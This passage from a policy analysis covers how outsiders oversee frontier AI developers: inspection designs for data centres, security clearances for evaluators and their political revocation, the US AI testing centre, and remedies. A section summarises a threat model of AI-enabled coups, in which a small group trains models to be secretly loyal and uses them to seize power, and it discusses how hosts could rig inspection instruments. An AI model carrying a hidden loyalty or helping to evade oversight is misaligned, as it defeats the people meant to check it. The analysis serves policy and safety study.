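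| Design | What could still leak | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs: the engineer always works beside a colleague from another country | Whatever the engineer sees and remembers | Anything the company keeps from both |
| Third-country staff: the Chinese and American members stay at home | Whatever the others see, if a government or company recruits one of them | A disguised training run that only a frontier specialist would recognise |
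| Host-supplied equipment | Whatever people see for themselves | Anything a rigged meter fails to record |
| Division of tasks: the engineer checks the building and its power supply, and others read the computer logs | The site's size, layout and electricity use | False logs, if the others miss or ignore the signs |
| Instruments that report only an agreed result | The result, and anything a hidden function sends out | Activity that the instrument doesn't measure |

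Pairing a Chinese engineer with an American colleague makes it harder for the engineer to plant a device or pocket a drive. It also protects China, because the American can't quietly drop an awkward finding if both must sign the report and either can add a dissent. Pairing can't stop the engineer from memorising things, so the company should assume that the Chinese government will learn whatever the engineer sees, and decide what to show on that basis.

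Third-country staff would reassure the company more than they would reassure China. Switzerland and Kenya have few people who have trained a frontier model, and China might suspect that an inspector from a country friendly to America would give America the benefit of the doubt. A Swiss inspector could also sell secrets to either side. Third-country staff make more sense for the most sensitive records than for the whole visit.

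The "Stephanie" affair shows why a host might insist on supplying the equipment. The host could then rig it, but random selection can reduce that risk. Suppose the company provides ten identical power meters. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take four others away to dismantle. Those four never go near the chips, so taking them away reveals no secrets. If the company has rigged two of the ten and the inspectors can recognise a rigged meter by dismantling it, they have a 67% chance of catching the company. The chance that they use one rigged meter without finding the other is only 11%, and rigging more or fewer meters wouldn't raise that chance.

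Dividing the tasks gives the Chinese engineer real work that reveals relatively little. The engineer could compare the building with its plans, count the racks and watch the electricity meter. Training a model and answering customers can produce different patterns of power use, though a company might be able to disguise them. The engineer could also choose at random which racks the team opens. If someone has tampered with the monitors on 20 of the 1,000 racks, opening 50 gives a 65% chance of finding at least one, and opening 100 gives an 88% chance. The Brazilian and Indian inspectors could examine the logs, which might contain technology that the company can't legally show a Chinese citizen without a licence. China would have to trust their account of what the logs contained.

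An instrument that reports only an agreed result would reduce that dependence. It might analyse the traffic between the chips and show a green light if it found no training above the limit. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed similar devices for nuclear warheads from 1996 to 2002, so that an inspector could confirm the presence of weapons plutonium without learning the bomb's design. The devices were never used for routine inspections. It is hard to build one that both sides trust, because the host fears that it contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspector fears that it has been rigged to always show green.

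The question also has to be fixed in advance. A single yes or no reveals very little, but if inspectors could keep changing the limit, they could pick out one value from 1,024 with ten answers. They could soon estimate the site's total activity to within a fraction of a percent.

Combining these designs is probably the best arrangement available now. The Chinese engineer would check the building, the power and the choice of racks, always with a colleague. Third-country specialists would read the logs, and the team would use meters selected at random. All six would work on UN-style contracts. An American engineer would get the same access to a Chinese data centre at about the same time. China would learn the size of the Texas site, its electricity use and what some of its racks look like, though it could have estimated part of this from satellite images and public records. The engineer would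 not see the weights or training methods.

The company could still train its model at an undeclared site. Even a perfect inspection in Texas would not reveal a site in Nevada, and the inspectorate would need satellite images, chip sales records or a whistleblower to find it.

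## Do clearance requirements leave oversight to people close to the state?

If every overseer of an AI company needed a security clearance, most of the work would probably go to people close to the American state, meaning those who work, have worked or hope to work again for the government or its contractors. A clearance rule can have this effect through selection (who qualifies and who chooses to apply), retention (the executive branch can withdraw clearances) and speech (secrecy duties continue after the job ends). Retention is the best documented of these, because the Trump administration has withdrawn clearances from its critics since 2025.

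### How many evaluators would be left?

Nobody publishes a count of people who could find a serious problem in a frontier model, or of how many of them could get a clearance. But an estimate with invented numbers can show which conditions matter most. Start with 1,000 competent evaluators in the United States and make three assumptions:

- Half are US citizens. This is a guess, because the Georgetown estimate of foreign-born and foreign-educated researchers doesn't measure citizenship.
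- An agency or a cleared contractor would sponsor 30% of those citizens. Most staff of a nonprofit with no classified contract would drop out here.
- Half of the people with a sponsor would accept the questionnaire, the wait and the lifelong duty of secrecy.

That leaves 1,000 × 50% × 30% × 50% = 75 people.

| Assumption changed | Low value | Pool | High value | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 30% | 45 | 70% | 105 |
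| Sponsorship | 10% | 25 | 60% | 150 |
| Willingness | 30% | 45 | 80% | 120 |
| All three | As above | 9 | As above | 336 |

The result is very uncertain, and refusals would reduce every figure. Sponsorship makes the most difference and is also the condition the government could change most easily. If agencies sponsored every willing citizen, the pool would grow from 75 to 250 with the checks as strict as before.

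Seventy-five people would be enough for a team of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, with 39 left over. Their backgrounds are a bigger worry than their number. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 competent evaluators have worked for the government or its contractors, and 60 of them end up among the 75, along with 15 of the other 800. People close to the state would then make up 80% of the pool, compared with 20% of competent evaluators.

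The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows that a pool of cleared advisers can include critics of the government. The court approves secret surveillance and usually hears only from the government. Since 2015 the law has required it to keep a list of at least five outside advisers who are eligible for access to classified information. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. The first five included Laura Donohue, a law professor who had argued that the bulk collection of phone records was unconstitutional, and Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo when it fought a secret surveillance order. At least three of the five, including Zwillinger, had also worked for the Justice Department.

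These advisers have helped change surveillance rules. In 2018, after hearing from some of them, the court found that the FBI's rules for searching Americans' communications were partly unlawful. A higher court upheld part of that ruling, and the FBI changed its rules. But the advisers were chosen by judges, not by the agencies whose surveillance was in question. An AI evaluator would usually need one of those agencies, or its contractor, as a sponsor.

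### Critics who lost their clearances

Since the Egan decision, courts have rarely stopped the executive branch from withdrawing a clearance. The executive branch was withdrawing technical advisers' clearances long before that decision. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime bomb laboratory, after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department cancelled the revocation in 2022, long after his death, because the process had been unfair.

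The revocations of 2025 were on a larger scale:

- In January, President Trump ordered the revocation of about 50 clearances. Nearly all belonged to former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter in 2020 about Hunter Biden's laptop.
- In March, another order covered Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris, New York's attorney general Letitia James and others, as the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) records. It also named Mark Zaid, a lawyer for national security whistleblowers.
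- Orders against four law firms suspended their lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and made government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.
- In April, Trump suspended clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed Chris Krebs. As head of the federal cybersecurity agency, Krebs had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its staff held clearances. Krebs resigned within days.
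- In August, the director of national intelligence revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials.

The disputes continued in August 2026, when Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, announced that he would sue to get his clearance back, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

The orders aimed at individuals named about 100 people, or roughly one in 40,000 of the more than four million who are eligible for a clearance, so an ordinary cleared engineer has little to fear. But officials didn't pick those 100 at random. The risk must be far higher for critics, such as an evaluator who publishes something that embarrasses the White House, though nobody can calculate it.

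SentinelOne is the closest parallel to an AI evaluator because the order affected colleagues nobody had accused of anything. If ten of a nonprofit's 60 staff had clearances and its founder angered the president, one order could stop all of its classified work. A nonprofit without cleared staff isn't completely safe from the government either, since the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic shut out foreign evaluators without affecting anyone's clearance.

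### Where the court cases stand

Zaid won the clearest victory in December 2025, when a federal judge blocked the government from applying the March order to him (Cappelletti, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*, 2025). The judge, Amir Ali, called the revocation "retribution" against a lawyer for representing people who complained about the government (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance*, 2025). Agencies can still revoke the clearance for independent reasons through their normal process. The government has appealed, arguing that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*, 2026).

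Four lower courts struck down the orders against the law firms, and an appeals court heard the government's challenge on 14 May 2026. The firms' lawyer complained that Trump skipped the 13-step analysis that agencies normally carry out (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026). The government's lawyer told the judges that they couldn't review a clearance revocation even if the president's reason was someone's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. One lawyer thought the clearance provisions gave the government one of its best chances of a partial win (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*).

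People with less famous cases still tend to lose. In April 2026, another appeals court rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that his agency had stalled his clearance in retaliation for earlier complaints of disability discrimination. The court relied on Egan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

Courts are more willing to make agencies follow their own procedures. In July a divided appeals court held that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must let intelligence officers appeal their dismissals over diversity-related assignments. According to Mealey's *Split 4th Circuit Affirms Injunction In Federal Officers’ DEIA Assignments Case* (2026), the majority reasoned that due process obliges agencies to obey their own binding regulations. Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI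 Firings Row* reports that the government has asked the full court to reconsider. The case concerns jobs, not clearances, but it suggests that a detailed, binding procedure would protect evaluators better than a general promise of fairness.

### What a cleared overseer can say

If the virologist concludes from her classified study that officials have badly understated how much a model could help a foreign weapons programme, what she can do with that conclusion depends on whom she tells.

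| | The public | Congress | An inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her classified finding | No, unless officials declassify it | Yes, through approved channels | Yes, if the office covers the agency concerned |
| A developer's confidential document, not classified | Only as her contract and the law allow | Sometimes; a subpoena would help | Mainly if it concerns a government programme |
| Her opinion, based on public facts | Yes, but she may have to submit it for review | Yes | Yes |

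The review in the bottom row is called prepublication review. Because she had access to compartmented intelligence, she signed an agreement to submit anything she writes that might draw on it, even fiction, before showing it to anyone without clearance. The agency is supposed to reply within 30 working days. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified. An evaluator with only a Secret clearance normally has no general duty to submit drafts, though an agency can add one by contract.

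A 1998 law lets employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern seems credible and then tells the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The law covers serious problems with intelligence activities, so if a developer's chief executive were misusing a model inside the company, the virologist might find that no inspector general had authority to investigate.

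Telling Congress about a secret program doesn't guarantee that the public finds out. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden knew from classified briefings how the government was collecting phone records, but he could only warn that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how officials were interpreting the law. The public learned about it two years later from Edward Snowden. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in a debate, but they can lose their committee seats for revealing secrets there, and very few have taken that risk.

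Evaluators without clearances also face limits on what they can disclose. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's November assessment. But a company's redactions are based on a contract that the two sides can renegotiate, while someone who reveals classified information can go to prison.

### Wrongdoing that cleared people exposed

Several of the best-known exposures of government misconduct came from people with clearances who worked through lawful channels. This is strong evidence against the idea that vetting makes overseers docile.

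The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-member federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, including classified ones. In a report published in January 2014, a 3–2 majority concluded that the bulk collection of phone records lacked a proper legal basis. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. However, the review came after Snowden's leak, and the board had gained a full-time chairman only a few weeks before the leak.

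Inspectors general have done similar work. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general found that interrogators had used unauthorised methods, though the public did not get a redacted version of the report until 2009. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The surveillance court had not appointed any of its outside advisers in that case.

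Also in 2019, an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but Atkinson told congressional committees that it existed. The House impeached Trump that December. The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) notes that Zaid was one of the whistleblower's lawyers.

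Cleared overseers did speak up, but the executive branch was later able to remove many of the people in those jobs, and the removals support the charge better than the exposures do. Trump dismissed Atkinson in 2020. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 inspectors general and removed three members of the privacy board, including Ed Felten, a computer scientist. That left the board with one member and unable to do most of its work. A judge later found that the dismissals of the inspectors general had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

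These cases can't show how often cleared people stay silent, because silence leaves no record unless someone exposes it. But they suggest that an overseer's independence matters more than whether the overseer has a clearance. Congress created these offices, gave them access to secrets and required them to report to somebody other than the people they investigated, whereas it has done none of this for a contractor with a clearance.

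### The American testing centre

This year's leadership changes at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, were about political control and had little to do with clearances. Collin Burns lost his job as director in April after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people believe this happened because the administration was hostile to Burns's former employer. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

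In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. They worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A detailed report on how a model fails can also help someone exploit it, so the concern is reasonable, but the centre could have withheld dangerous details and still published its conclusions. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, called for the centre to publish its research where possible and noted that its reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

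The pause wasn't complete. Khanna's letter quotes a July assessment by the centre and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Assessments of American models are a better test of the centre's independence from the government and American developers.

The White House has since moved closer to running the centre. The commerce secretary invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, and in October the administration planned to move three senior staff to the White House to report to them (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). Cairncross is one of the officials who ordered the pause in publication. In November two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices,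 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a connection to the president could bring more influence and money to the centre, whose annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Even an independent centre doesn't protect the public if nobody listens to it, and CAISI had lacked influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as peripheral to the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it seems to have tested one of them days earlier.

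There is still a case for government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That is plausible if the main danger is that developers pay their own assessors, but less plausible if the danger comes from the White House.

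### Would federally funded research centres widen the pool?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for dangerous models and decide which models meet it, which means nobody outside can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access.

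The proposed remedy is to use federally funded research and development centres, which are private, usually nonprofit or university-run organisations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The Defense Department would designate some of them as third-party assessors, but cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners. The federation names MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as candidates. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

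This would widen the current pool, because hundreds of engineers who don't work for the NSA could check its tests. In the estimate above, these engineers already have sponsors. But it would not help evaluators without sponsors, and if officials came to treat the research centres as the only acceptable outsiders, METR and SecureBio could lose the access they have now.

The centres are also less independent of the state than of the developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four candidates. The Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, the part the federation proposes, works mainly for the NSA. Its mathematicians might be the best people in the country to find an error in the benchmark, but they would be reporting it to their main customer. The Federation of American Scientists' earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s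 AI Agenda*, would have the Commerce Department sponsor a new AI research centre. That centre could check the NSA's work without depending on the Defense Department, though it would still depend on the executive branch.

The proposal is sound for the classified benchmark, which someone with a clearance has to check, but it would be a poor model for examining how a company's leaders use their own systems.

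### When the state and the company are on the same side

Outside oversight usually relies on the government to restrain the company, or on the company to resist the government. Neither works if the leaders of both cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, whether its members run a government or an AI company. They identify three reasons why AI makes this easier:

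- Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an illegal order. AI systems that do the same work might simply obey.
- A few people could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The loyalty could survive as the model helps to build its successors, and could spread to the army if the army uses those models.
- A small group could have sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning and designing weapons, while everyone else still had older ones.

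A head of state could supply legal authority and the power to classify information, and an AI company's chief executive could supply the models. If all the outsiders with access held clearances, the head of state could also remove those outsiders.

It is very unclear how likely such collusion is. Relations between the government and AI companies aren't always friendly. According to Gizmodo, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk this year after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. That public dispute is some evidence against collusion, at least with Anthropic, but collusion would require only one willing developer with a strong enough model.

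But unvetted overseers also pose a serious risk. If one turned out to be a spy, a foreign government could steal the same systems and use them with no outside oversight. An evaluator with deep enough access could also plant a secret loyalty in a model. The victims would include the people the overseer was meant to protect, who never agreed to that risk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept much of this. They recommend strong information security at AI companies, partly to stop insiders from tampering with models. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties, testing by several independent groups, and more oversight capacity in the executive and the legislature.

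The case for requiring clearances is strongest for people who could copy or alter a model. But to notice collusion, an overseer mostly needs to see training logs and records of who used the model and for what, and to talk with staff. A developer can allow all of this without giving the overseer any way to take the weights.

Variety among overseers also matters because one threat can silence several people. Suppose three cleared evaluators discover the scheme, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. If their decisions were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would report it. If the same official can revoke all three clearances and the evaluators all respond to that threat alike, the chance is only 50%, and adding a fourth cleared evaluator who responds the same way doesn't raise it. Adding an uncleared evaluator would raise it to 65%, even if that person sees less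 and has only a 30% chance of both noticing and reporting the scheme. The uncleared evaluator also adds some risk of theft, which is a good reason for vetting, but the official doesn't have to be the one who does it.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | Selection | Retention | Speech | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of cleared and uncleared people | Helps a lot | Some people stay if others lose access | Helps with unclassified evidence | Officials could classify more |
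| Decisions outside the executive | Helps if the body is fair | Helps a lot | No direct effect | The Constitution, for classified information |
| Appeal rights | Helps people refused unfairly | Helps if appeals are fast | Reduces fear of retaliation | Delay |
| Public summaries | None | Makes removals visible | Helps a lot | Officials control the wording |

Teams that mix cleared and uncleared members are the easiest to set up, because a developer can agree to one without a new law. The cleared members would run tests that rely on classified information, and the uncleared members would examine the company's controls and internal use of its models. Both groups would sign the unclassified report. Officials could undermine this arrangement by classifying awkward evidence where they have the authority, so the report should include the number of items that uncleared members lost access to during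 the review.

Taking clearance decisions away from the executive branch would be the strongest protection against political revocations, but it may be impossible for classified information. The government argues in Zaid's case that the Constitution gives the executive branch power over these decisions, and Egan supports at least part of that argument. Congress has more freedom to set rules for access to private companies' secrets, and it could assign that vetting to a body whose members it and the courts help appoint. The removals at the privacy board suggest that fixed terms and partisan balance wouldn't protect those members if the president could still dismiss them.

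Appeals have to be quick because the executive order gives the government at most 30 days to test a new model. Zaid waited nine months for his injunction, and an evaluator who waited that long to win an appeal would miss the equivalent of about nine testing windows. People should therefore keep their access until someone independent has heard their appeal, unless there is evidence of an immediate danger. Federal law already forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing, but it protects only certain disclosures, and the executive branch reviews the complaints.

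Public summaries are easy to produce, but the current system has almost none. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give Congress's audit office a role. The administration finished its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). After the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued, the administration agreed that month to a deal over the records but then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

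Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that the government could keep the tests secret and publish the level of ability that triggers a review. Export rules on chips already work this way. A useful summary would also state which models the government tested, whether each crossed the threshold, how many evaluators lost access during the year and whether any evaluator disagreed with the result. Each dissenter should be able to add a paragraph in their own words, and officials should be able to remove only classified facts from it, leaving a visible gap.
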